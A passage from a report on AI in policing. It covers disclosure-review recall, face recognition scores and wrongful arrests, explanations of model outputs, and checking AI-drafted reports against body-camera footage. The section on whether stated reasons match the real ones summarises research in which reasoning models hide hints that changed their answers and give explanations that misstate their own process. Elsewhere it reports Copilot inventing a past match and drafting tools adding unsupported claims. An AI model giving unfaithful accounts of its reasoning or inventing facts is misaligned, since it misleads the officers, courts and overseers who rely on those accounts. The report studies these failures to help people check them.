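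The officer also needs to revisit her earlier decisions. A message about a jacket may have seemed irrelevant to her in April but important in June. The reader who judged the sample was also relying on the April understanding of the case, so he should review the 1,500 items again with the defence statement beside him. The earlier figure of 91% only estimates how well the police did by that April understanding.

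The police cannot wait for the defence to set out its case. According to the Home Office, Leveson found that defence statements are often late or inadequate, and some suspects will have said nothing at interview. Searching early for the likely defences takes a day or two. It also fits the duty to pursue lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect, which applies long before the defence serves its statement.

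### Comparing software with human readers

Reading more may not be the best response to this uncertainty, because evidence from civil litigation suggests that people don't reliably find everything. Roitblat cites a 2010 study he conducted with two colleagues, in which two teams of human reviewers achieved recall of 49% and 54%. He says computer systems were at least as accurate.

The most recent comparison, Cormack and Grossman's October 2026 reanalysis, shows how easily such results mislead. In the Redgrave trial, junior contract lawyers labelled the entire collection, first reading 34,409 documents in an order suggested by a machine-learning tool and later reading the remaining 10,595. The generative AI tool separately labelled every document, and the senior expert independently judged a random 1,000.

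Measured against the expert, machine learning followed by the lawyers' review achieved 64% recall, with a 95% interval from 52% to 75%, compared with the generative tool's 88%. Redgrave's lawyers reported this as a comparison between two technologies, and it attracted several headlines. But the lawyers had been able to reject documents that the machine-learning tool selected, and nobody had checked the generative tool's selections in the same way. Cormack and Grossman compared like with like:

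| Who has the final say | Recall with machine learning | Recall with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers accept or reject what the software selected | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software alone | 97% | 88% |

Generative AI's advantage disappears in both rows. The 97% should also be read with some caution, because the machine-learning tool had selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, and fewer than one in ten of them would have been relevant. The researchers trained an older, cheaper type of classifier on only 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions. It was about as effective as the generative tool and agreed with the expert more closely than the lawyers did.

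The main difficulty was that human judgments of relevance were inconsistent. The expert and the junior lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either considered relevant. In the earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, agreement between professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%. When one person judged the same documents at different times, agreement was 60% to 81%. A recall figure therefore measures how well a search matches one reader's idea of relevance, and the report of an elusion test should name that reader and state the instructions they were given.

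The trial has clear limits as evidence for police work, because it covered one dispute, one team of lawyers and one set of prompts, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid litigation had attracted so much press coverage that the result may not carry over to less publicised cases, such as one involving the friend's phone. Still, the lawyers missed relevant documents whichever tool had selected them, so an officer who reads everything the software selects will probably miss some too.

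### Whether a high recall figure is good enough

Roitblat defends incomplete searches by arguing that parties need the facts, and the same fact often appears in many documents. A search could therefore miss half the relevant documents without missing anything new. He tested this on about 12 million web pages sorted into 64 topics. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times, and in 95% of the shuffles the first 18% of pages included at least one on every topic. He concludes that even when a search has found only half the relevant documents, there is less than a 5% chance that further searching will uncover significant new information.

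This is a useful corrective to the idea that every missed document is a disaster. Most of the 380 missed items on the friend's phone probably repeat things the officer already knows. But the 5% figure depends on how common the missing fact is. Suppose the reviewers have found $I$ relevant documents and missed $M$, and a fact appears in a proportion $p$ of relevant documents. If the missed documents are a random selection, the chance that the fact is absent from the first group and present in the second is

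$$(1-p)^I \times \left[1-(1-p)^M\right]$$

With 50,000 documents in each group, Roitblat uses a $p$ of 0.006%, which makes the chance of having missed the fact 0.05 × 0.95, or about 5%. For a rarer fact, present in one relevant document in 72,000, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If only one document contains the fact, the chance at 50% recall is 50%.

The rarest topic in his collection appeared on about 17 pages, but an alibi may rest on a single voice note. If the software missed items at random, an officer working at 91% recall would have a 9% chance of missing that note. The real chance is higher, because a query about the stolen phone makes the software less likely to retrieve alibi messages.

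Roitblat excludes from his analysis two other ways that further effort can produce new information. Lawyers may discover new questions during the case, or they may fail to recognise the importance of something they have already read. His example of the second is a bribery investigation in which "chocolates" turned out to be code for bribes. Both happen in criminal disclosure. A defence statement raises new questions almost by design, and an officer may read "He's not coming out" without realising that it concerns the suspect.

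Criminal cases also differ from civil litigation, where one side asks for documents on stated subjects and the other looks for documents that match. The police and prosecution have to look for material that might undermine their own case, often before they know what the defence will be. Ferguson (2020), in *Big Data Prosecution and Brady*, found that the data systems American prosecutors were adopting had not been designed to identify material covered by the *Brady* duty. A tool with 95% recall for evidence of robbery could work exactly as instructed and still find nothing that helps the defence.

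According to a commentary on Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' articles, people could have found the material in some of the most significant recent disclosure failures but did not recognise its importance. This supports the objection that finding relevant items is only part of the work. It also gives some support to the government's hope that officers who spend less time listing files will spend more time thinking about them.

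The case for letting software decide what officers read first is strong. Officers cannot read everything in the largest investigations and cannot do so reliably in smaller ones, so if a rule required them to, nobody could honestly sign the certificates. But the evidence does not show that a high recall figure means the police have found what would help the accused. To establish that, they need the separate searches, and somebody who understands the defence has to read the results.

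### From missed documents to the choices behind them

Disclosure disputes have usually concerned what the prosecution missed. The Mondaq commentary predicts that they will shift towards the decisions that led a system to treat a document as irrelevant. Peters & Peters expects arguments about configuration, training data, prompts and audit trails to move from civil litigation into the criminal courts.

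The police made some of these decisions, such as the query and the cut-off on the friend's phone. With a proper log, they can explain these choices, and a court can decide whether they were reasonable. The supplier made others, such as which data to train the model on, and may treat them as commercially sensitive. Mondaq's commentator points out that the prosecution may not have this information, so ordering it to disclose more might not help.

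The prediction is probably right for large fraud cases, where both sides can afford experts. In an ordinary robbery case, a defence lawyer on legal aid is unlikely to start with the model's training data. She will usually need to point to a missing message before anyone examines the settings that hid it, and her client or his sister may be the only person who can tell her it exists.

Peters & Peters asks what a defence team can demand, and from whom, if it suspects that the prosecution's AI has missed something. The government has not yet given a full answer. It has accepted the proposal on defence search terms only in principle, but this may be its most useful concession for the robbery suspect. His lawyer could ask for a search for "Deano" and "sister" across all 200,000 items without understanding how the ranking worked, and the search would take seconds.

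## Reading match scores and machine explanations

The cousin's voice note never reached an officer because the software ranked it too low. In face recognition, the greater danger is usually that the software can rank an innocent person at the top because they look like the offender. Suppose the police in the robbery case had no suspect, only a frame from the shop's camera showing the man in the red jacket, and an officer searched for his face in a database of custody photographs.

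### From a face to a list of candidates

The frame that the officer submits is called the probe image. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawsuit over an arrest in Florida, the software usually then detects the face, may resize or enhance it, and converts it into a list of numbers called a template.

In current systems, a neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers. Its developers train it on many photographs of the same people, adjusting it until pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. These lists resemble the embeddings that some tools use to rank messages. The individual numbers need not correspond to any feature an officer could name, such as the width of a nose.

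The software then calculates a similarity score between the probe's template and every template in the database, and returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list for a person to examine. An agency can set it to return every face that scores above a threshold, or a fixed number such as the top 20. If it returns the top 20, the officer gets 20 faces even if the database contains no photograph of the offender.

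Suppliers display the score on different scales, including percentages and numbers up to 1,000, and the choice can be arbitrary. For example, cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. If a supplier added 1 and halved the result to get a percentage, a similarity of 0.86 would appear as "93%", and a similarity of zero would appear as "50%". An officer would be wrong to read "93%" as a 7% chance of error, because the figure is only a rescaled similarity score.

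A more extreme example comes from a lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, where police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face recognition system flagged him as a man the casino had banned. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a former security officer at the casino swore he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%, some for people who looked nothing alike. He estimated that around half of all alerts were false, while the casino's security director testified that about 10% were. Even at 10%, a guard who treated every alert as an identification would regularly have stopped the wrong person.

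### What a match is worth

To judge a match, an officer needs to know how often the system matches innocent people and how many innocent people it searched. Suppose the database holds one million photographs, each of a different person, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000. The search will match about ten innocent people. If the offender is also in the database and matches, an officer who picked one of the about eleven matches at random would be right about 9% of the time.

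The offender may not be in the database, however, and a poor image may fail to match him if he is. Let $q$ be the chance that he is there, $t$ the chance that the system then matches him, $N$ the number of innocent people searched and $f$ the false match rate. Over many such searches, the share of matches that are correct is about

$$\frac{qt}{qt+Nf}$$

If $q$ is 0.5 and $t$ is 0.9, this gives 0.45/(0.45 + 10), or about 4%.

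The top candidate is more likely to be the offender than a person picked at random, because a good system often ranks the true match first. How often it does so depends on the image, and if the offender is not in the database, the top candidate is always innocent.

Raising the threshold makes a match more likely to be correct, but the system misses more offenders. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false match rate to 1 in 10 million but also cuts $t$ to 0.7. The expected number of innocent matches falls to 0.1, and about 78% of matches are correct, but the system misses three in ten of the offenders who are in the database. The 78% holds only if half of all offenders are in the database, which the supplier cannot know.

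The same match score can be weaker evidence when it comes from a larger database, so the size of the database matters as much as the threshold. According to the ACLU complaint, FACES, a system run by a Florida sheriff's office, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. At the invented rate of 1 in 100,000, one search of the database would produce about 385 innocent matches. If detectives instead compared the probe with 1,000 people whom other evidence had placed near the shops, they could expect only 0.01 innocent matches. If the offender was certainly among those people and $t$ was 0.9, about 99% of matches would be correct. In practice that percentage would be lower, because people of the same age, sex and ethnicity tend to resemble one another more than people picked at random.

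A correct match may also lead police to the wrong man. In Jacksonville, Florida, someone exchanging sexual messages with an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl sent photographs of a supermarket manager, taken from the internet. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that officers used face recognition to identify the man in the photographs and arrested him. The software had identified him correctly, but he had not sent the messages. In the robbery case, a perfect match would establish who was wearing the red jacket, but the police would still need evidence that he took the phone.

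### Why a line-up may only repeat the match

After a search, detectives often show a witness photographs of the top candidate and several fillers, who are people known to be innocent. This may not be a separate check on the search, for a reason given in the ACLU complaint. The software chose the candidate because he looks like the offender, while the police chose the fillers because they look like the candidate, so even an innocent candidate is likely to be the person in the line-up who most resembles the witness's memory.

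Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the candidate has a one in eleven chance of being the offender, and a witness picks out the true offender 60% of the time. If witnesses would pick an innocent candidate only 10% of the time, an identification raises the probability to

$$\frac{1\times0.6}{1\times0.6+10\times0.1}\approx 38\%$$

If the innocent candidate is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, the 0.1 becomes 0.5 and the probability is about 11%. It was 9% before the line-up, so even a confident identification by the witness adds almost nothing.

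A witness who rejects the software's candidate is more informative, because she does so despite the resemblance. Evidence unrelated to his appearance, such as phone location data or a receipt, is also more informative.

The match can also affect how officers treat evidence against it. Killinger had a driver's licence showing that he was not the banned man. According to Biometric Update, the arresting officer suggested that an employee at the state's licensing agency might have conspired to provide it. A detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

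### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in front of his family. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts that the police held him overnight and then showed him two stills from a shop's security footage. He told them he was not the man in the pictures. Facial recognition software had matched his driver's licence photograph with footage of a 2018 theft from a watch shop, and a witness had then picked him from a photo line-up.

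Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting information from the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) makes the settlement's rules enforceable for four years. Detroit police may not hold a line-up based on a face recognition lead alone. They must first have an independent and reliable reason to suspect the person. To seek an arrest warrant, they must have further independent evidence beyond the lead and the line-up. These rules address the risk of arresting someone who only looks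 like the suspect.

The line-up must be blind: the officer running it does not know which person is the suspect. Only eyewitnesses may take part. They must see the photographs one at a time, and officers may not tell them that software produced the lead. The photograph from the search may not appear in the line-up. If the search returned a lookalike, a different photograph of that person would still resemble the offender, so the requirement for independent evidence matters more than how the line-up is run.

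Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. With any warrant request, the police must attach a report containing the probe image before and after enhancement, a list of its defects and a warning that the result is not a positive identification. The report must also give the number of other photographs of the same person in the database, with their dates. If there are six and the software returned only one, a reader can ask why the others did not match. The directive's list of required disclosures omits the other candidates and their scores, and without those a reader cannot tell whether the lead scored well above the other candidates or only slightly above them.

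The rules allow searches only of still images, and only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and the most serious home invasions. The theft that led police to Williams would not qualify. Detroit also had to audit its past cases and notify prosecutors of any arrest based only on a lead, or only on a lead and a line-up. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the settlement also requires officer training.

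### What an officer swore about Robert Dillon

The Florida complaint concerns Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. He lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The complaint, filed in July 2026, gives one side's allegations, which no court had then decided. According to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment because of the lawsuit.

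An officer at the restaurant used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. In the pictures, the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigating officer sent pictures to neighbouring forces, and a sergeant at the Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition. The sergeant reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not mention the number of candidates or their scores, and that the investigating officer did not ask.

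In his sworn application for an arrest warrant, the investigating officer repeated the 93% figure. He wrote that the restaurant's manager had picked Dillon from a line-up, and that Dillon was "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge would naturally read this as two pieces of evidence agreeing with each other. The complaint lists what the officer allegedly left out:

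- The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- Licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- Dillon had denied involvement by telephone, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.
- The manager had been busy with other work and had not seen or heard the whole encounter.
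- The probe image was poor, and the officer's own department treated recognition results strictly as leads.

The manager's remark about a regular customer is very hard to reconcile with a man who lived at the other end of the state, and the police could have checked the scar against the footage in minutes. None of these facts proves innocence, since plate readers don't cover every road and guilty people deny things. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after the man's lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work that day.

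The 93% figure may have done more harm than a vague reference to a possible match, because it sounds like a measured probability. If the allegations are right, an accurate sentence would have impressed few judges. It would have read something like "a search using a photograph of a screen, with the face turned and partly in shadow, returned a list of candidates that included Mr Dillon, and I do not know how many others were on it".

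Other affidavits have allegedly erred in the opposite direction by not mentioning the software. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, swore that he had found Alain Vizcay Osorio's police photograph using investigative tools and that it matched a man on a bank's video. Osorio had been working in Nebraska at the time, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report. NACDL, an American defence lawyers' group, argues in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) that an Ohio detective did much the same. He wrote that police had "received an identification" when the search had supplied photographs of several people.

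In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed. At this stage, the judge had to assume that Osorio's account was true. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He accepted that face recognition was probably more reliable than a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, but held that trusting either without question was much the same in principle. The comparison understates the value of face recognition, since a match in a small, well-chosen group can be strong evidence. But it is fair when an affidavit conceals where the match came from, because a judge reading it cannot tell a strong match from a worthless one.

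### What a tool can offer as an explanation

Nowack and colleagues interviewed 12 investigators at a British law enforcement agency, some of whom wanted tools to produce a report explaining each output. The researchers suggest adding a confidence score for how likely the output is to be correct, which a similarity score does not measure. To produce a confidence score, a supplier would have to test the tool on cases with known answers and show, for example, that about 90% of the outputs scored at 90% were right. The score would then be reliable only for cases like those in the test. The interviews are evidence of what investigators would like, but not that it would help them catch mistakes.

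The available explanations fall into four main kinds. A feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. This division is exact for a ranking tool that adds up word weights, but the software has to estimate it for a neural network. In face recognition, the software might cover one part of the picture at a time and recalculate the similarity score. If covering the eyes cuts the score from 0.86 to 0.60 and covering the mouth cuts it only to 0.84, the heat map will highlight the eyes.

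An officer can learn a little from such a map, for instance that the match depended on a shadow or a pair of glasses. But an innocent lookalike with eyes like the offender's could produce the same map. Some maps also poorly reflect what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased what image-recognition networks had learned by replacing their settings with random ones. Some mapping methods still produced almost the same maps, largely because they were tracing the edges in the picture.

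A tool can instead explain an output by showing similar cases it has processed. In face recognition, these are the other candidates on the list. If the top three similarity scores are 0.86, 0.85 and 0.85, the software has barely distinguished the suspect from two other people, whatever percentage it gives him. An officer can see this without knowing anything about neural networks.

In a counterfactual rerun, the officer changes one input and checks whether the output changes. She could submit another frame of the man in the red jacket, or the original frame without enhancement. If the leading candidate drops to 300th place, she has good reason to doubt the match. If he stays first, she has learned less, because a lookalike may stay first too.

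Reruns also work on large language models, but their output varies randomly between runs, so one comparison is not enough. Suppose an LLM labels messages as relevant or not, and the prompt mentions that the suspect has a previous conviction. The officer could run one message ten times with that sentence and ten times without it. If the model labels the message relevant nine times with the sentence and twice without it, the conviction is almost certainly affecting the label, and the officer would have to decide whether it should.

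The easiest explanation to get is a paragraph of reasons from the LLM itself. Thorne warned that such a paragraph may be newly generated text, and researchers have tested how much the stated reasons can differ from what produced the answer.

### Whether stated reasons match the real ones

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. The hint might be a remark that a professor favoured that answer, or a note hidden in the data accompanying the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether the reasoning it had written before answering mentioned the hint.

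Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in only 39%. Claude's reasoning was also longer on average when it left the hint out (about 2,060 tokens) than when it mentioned it (about 1,440), so the amount of detail in an explanation was no sign that it was candid.

The rate varies with the model and the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans used a similar design and found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length.

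Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then separately asked the same question the other way round. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. This after-the-fact justification appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. So a model can be consistent on simple comparisons and still fail to mention a hint that changed its answer.

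Researchers can sometimes compare the reasons a model gives with the calculation inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model correctly answered 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school, which did not match the calculation the researchers had traced.

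METR, which tests AI systems, partly defended written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When hints were so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used them. This is encouraging for long analytical tasks, but less so for labelling a short message as irrelevant, which a model can do without writing out any steps.

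These experiments all used models that suppliers have since replaced, and they tested puzzles and factual questions rather than case files, so nobody should apply the percentages to a current police product. The method is easier to transfer than the results. Chen and colleagues detected the hint's influence by running each question with and without it, which is a counterfactual rerun. A force can do the same with a previous conviction to check whether it affects the tool's labels, without relying on the model's explanation.

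### Interpretable models and tested accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for using models that people can follow from the start rather than trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that if an explanation matched the original model in every case, the original would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and its reader cannot tell which.

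Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from one Florida county, a short list of rules predicted rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS did. The rules predicted rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check whether his age, sex and number of offences were recorded correctly. He can also object to the rules themselves, for example because they count his sex against him. It is difficult to make such an objection if the formula is secret.

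Garrett and Rudin (2023), in *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics*, extend the argument to police evidence, including face recognition. They dispute the assumption that opaque systems are more accurate, and they want the government to bear a substantial burden to justify using such systems in criminal cases.

The opposing view is that whether a system works matters more than whether people can follow it. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argues that careful testing of accuracy can justify relying on a tool that nobody understands. An interpretable system that misidentified more people would leave those people worse off.

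Much of the disagreement is about whether interpretable models are less accurate, and the answer probably depends on the task. For tables of ages and convictions, Rudin has strong evidence that they lose little accuracy. For sorting text, the older classifier in Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis did about as well as the generative tool, which also supports her view. Faces are a harder case. Rudin and her colleagues have built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but police forces buy systems based on less transparent networks. A force would need to see an interpretable alternative perform as well on its own footage before switching.

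A supplier may report excellent results on clear, front-facing photographs, but these are weak evidence of how the system will perform on a phone picture of a screen, like the one in the Dillon case. The argument for preferring accuracy to interpretability holds only if somebody has tested the system on images as bad as the one in the case, against a database as large, and the officer knows the result. Otherwise, she lacks both an explanation and a relevant error rate.

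### Which explanations help an officer

An explanation is useful to an officer if it could lead her to doubt the output or tells her what to check next. Useful explanations include the full candidate list, other photographs of the candidate, an accurate description of the probe image, an error rate measured under similar conditions, and the results of rerunning the search. Word weights can also help, because an officer who sees that a tool gives weight to "phone" but none to "asleep" knows to run another search.

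A match percentage without an error rate mostly reassures the officer, and so does a heat map of a face. An LLM's stated reasons can suggest where to look, if she checks each one against the evidence. Fluent reasons may make matters worse if they give her the impression that somebody has already checked them.

Even a full explanation of the software may not be enough to support a decision to arrest. In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota after a face recognition search. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) reports that she spent more than five months in jail and that police do not know exactly how the software selected her. Her lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that the detective sought a warrant without corroborating the match.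 Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee on the day of the fraud. A perfect account of the algorithm could not have shown the detective this, though it might have shown him that her face resembled the one on the bank's video.

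## Checking AI-drafted statements and reports against their sources

An officer can check an AI-drafted report far more directly than a face match, because most of its sentences describe something a person said or did, often on camera. The check takes patience but little technical skill. Thorne wants a suitably qualified person to compare important AI-generated material with the original evidence, and concedes that this takes some of the time the software saves.

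The officer's comparison of an AI-drafted report with the recording may be the only one anyone makes. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites a year-long trial in London in which 814 officers made 48,281 body-worn recordings. Officers reported that prosecutors and other investigators often could not view the footage. A prosecutor who can't watch the recording has to rely on the written account.

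### Splitting a draft into claims

In an invented example, an officer stops the robbery suspect the day after the robbery, and a tool drafts this report from the audio of the officer's camera:

> At 14:05 I stopped the suspect on Mill Road. I told him to keep his hands where I could see them. He became agitated and reached into his jacket. Fearing that he had a weapon, I took hold of his right arm. I then searched him and found a phone in his inside pocket. He said, "It's my mate's."

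This reads like an ordinary police report, and the officer remembers the stop in much the same way. He can check it as follows:

1. Save the draft unaltered (in Draft One, this depends on whether the agency has turned retention on) and work on a copy.
2. Split each sentence into single claims, meaning statements that could be true or false independently of each other. "He became agitated and reached into his jacket" contains two.
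3. Link each claim to a moment in the recording or a line in the source. Play the recording itself, because software probably wrote the transcript too.
4. Mark the claim *supported* if the source shows or states it, *unsupported* if the source contradicts it or contains nothing on it, and *inferred* if it is a conclusion from something else in the source.
5. Correct or delete the unsupported claims. Replace each inference with the observation behind it, unless it is a conclusion the officer himself drew at the time.
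6. Put the draft aside, play the whole recording from the beginning and list everything that matters to the case. Then look for each item on the list in the draft.

The first five steps produce this table:

| Claim | What the recording contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The stop was on Mill Road at 14:05 | Street sign visible, clock at 14:05:10 | Supported |
| The officer told the suspect to keep his hands visible | Audible at 14:05:28 | Supported |
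| The suspect became agitated | At 14:05:33 he asks "What's this about?" twice, more loudly the second time | Inferred |
| He reached into his jacket | At 14:05:41 his right hand moves toward the jacket and stops short of it; at 14:09 the officer tells a colleague that he "reached toward his jacket" | Unsupported |
| The officer feared a weapon | Nobody mentions a weapon | Inferred |
| The officer took hold of his right arm | Visible at 14:05:42 | Supported |
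| The phone was in his inside pocket | Visible at 14:06:20 | Supported |
| The suspect said, "It's my mate's" | The words are audible at 14:06:31, but a friend standing behind the suspect says them | Unsupported |

The officer said the man "reached toward" his jacket, but the draft has "reached into". Anyone skimming the report could miss the change because the phrases describe almost the same movement. But a hand inside a jacket may already be on a knife, which matters to a court deciding whether the officer had good reason to seize the man's arm.

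The last sentence of the draft gets the words right but attributes them to the wrong speaker. If the suspect said "It's my mate's", he was carrying somebody else's phone the day after a phone robbery, but if his friend said it, he meant that the phone was the suspect's own.

The recording cannot show whether the officer feared a weapon. The software may have added the fear because police reports often give it as the reason for taking hold of somebody. If the officer did feel it, he can keep the sentence as his own evidence. Otherwise he should delete it, even if it explains his next action well.

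The sixth step reveals two omissions from the report. At 14:05:37, the officer asks, "Have you got any ID on you?" The suspect's hand moves four seconds later. Without the question, he seems to reach for his jacket in defiance of an order. At 14:07:15, he says, "I was at my sister's last night." An investigator who read that in the report would have an obvious reason to search both phones for the sister, and might find her message about the sofa and the cousin's voice note. The officer could have checked all eight claims perfectly and still not noticed that either remark was missing.

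A corrected passage might read: "I asked him for identification. He moved his right hand toward his jacket but did not reach inside it. I took hold of his right arm." The report should also include what he said about his sister.

A colleague who has not read the draft can help with the sixth step, since the officer now has the draft's version of events in mind. This takes very little time for a recording of a few minutes, but a force will probably have to reserve it for more serious cases when the recording is a two-hour interview. Software can speed up the third step by suggesting a time in the recording for each claim, but the officer still has to play that part. Asking the model that wrote the draft whether the draft is accurate does not verify it.

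### Plausible errors and missing sources

The most publicized errors are often the least dangerous. In Heber City, Utah, a draft police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up a film playing in the background. No officer would sign that by accident, but many might miss a plausible error, such as a false statement that a man "reached into his jacket".

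West Midlands Police used plausible but false information from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in material about a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. Copilot referred to disorder at an earlier match involving the Israeli football club, but Thorne reports that this earlier match never took place.

The invented match seemed plausible because a case for excluding supporters would normally cite trouble at previous games. The inspectorate of constabulary reviewed how the force had prepared its advice and found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone with that bias is unlikely to check a match that supports their conclusion, although checking a list of Maccabi's past fixtures would have revealed the error in a minute.

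This error also differs from the ones in the Mill Road report because it did not come from a recording or interview. An officer who asks a chatbot a general question gets claims without a source, so at the third step he has nothing to link them to. He should mark such claims unsupported until he finds independent evidence for them in the original record, such as a match report or a log from the police force on duty. If a colleague has pasted Copilot's answer into a briefing, checking against the briefing would only confirm that the colleague copied it correctly.

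### *R v Gibson*

In September 2026, the Court of Appeal considered a victim personal statement, in which a victim describes how a crime has affected them. The statement drew on a genuine interview but was still unfit for use. The prosecution had relied on it at the sentencing hearing of Jerome Gibson, who received 44 months in prison after pleading guilty to grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article and two offences of damaging property.

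A police officer had apparently produced the victim personal statement by uploading the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, set out his instructions. He asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", focused on the knife offence but also covering the rest of the abuse. He wanted a statement that "meets the higher harm category for sentencing", and he quoted from the sentencing guideline. He told Copilot to aim for the heaviest possible sentence and to write something moving enough to "make a judge or reader weep".

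Gibson sought permission to appeal against his sentence, partly on the ground that the prosecution had relied on this statement. The Court of Appeal rejected that ground and held that the statement had not increased the sentence. The sentencing judge had apparently recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied on only a few facts from it, namely that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he intended to kill her. She had said both in her interview, and the court was satisfied that Copilot had not made them up.

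The court nevertheless called the officer's use of AI "deplorable". It said the police should never produce a witness statement "of any kind in this way", and nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. By then the officer was off frontline duties and under investigation over his conduct in this case and others.

Claim-by-claim checking might not have stopped this statement. It drew on what the victim had said, although the court thought it read very much like advocacy. Suppose a victim speaks for an hour, talks about a knife for three minutes, and also says that she is sleeping better and that her mother has been a great help. A statement that includes only the frightening parts could pass the first five steps without correction and still misrepresent her.

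The second reading of the source should catch some of this if the reader lists the remarks that make the harm seem smaller as well as those that make it seem greater. The reader can also compare proportions. In the invented interview, the knife takes up three minutes of the hour (5%), so if it fills half the statement, somebody should ask the victim whether she would give it that much weight. She may well say yes, because three minutes can be the part she thinks about every day, so the imbalance alone does not prove that the statement is wrong.

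Reading the prompt is quicker than either check. An instruction to aim for the highest sentence is reason enough to discard the software's output without examining it. The style gave the judge in *Gibson* some warning, but the judge would have had much less to notice if the officer had asked for the same slant in plain, restrained language.

The scope of the court's prohibition is unclear, because "in this way" could mean using AI to write a statement from a transcript, or using it to write one designed to increase the sentence. Dolan and Hill, both barristers, take the narrower view that the court objected to the corruption of the evidence and that AI was merely the means. They point out that police officers routinely and properly write statements for witnesses. They say such a statement must reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and contain only facts, not argument, and that the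 witness must read it or hear it read before signing it as true.

Their reading seems better, since the officer's instructions would have been just as improper if he had given them to a human ghostwriter. An officer in England or Wales still has little reason to test that reading while the national pause on preparing court statements with AI remains in place. The victim's signature may not solve the problem, because she may sincerely sign a moving and broadly accurate account of what happened to her even though she would never have put it that way herself.

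### AI descriptions of police video

The AI tools that researchers have so far studied with body-worn footage use only the sound, so they cannot detect whether a hand went toward a jacket or into it. Mustafa and Husain, at the University of Surrey, tested four systems that also analyse the picture. Three were general models from 2026, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fourth was an experimental system that the researchers had assembled from several components, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and that police have not used.

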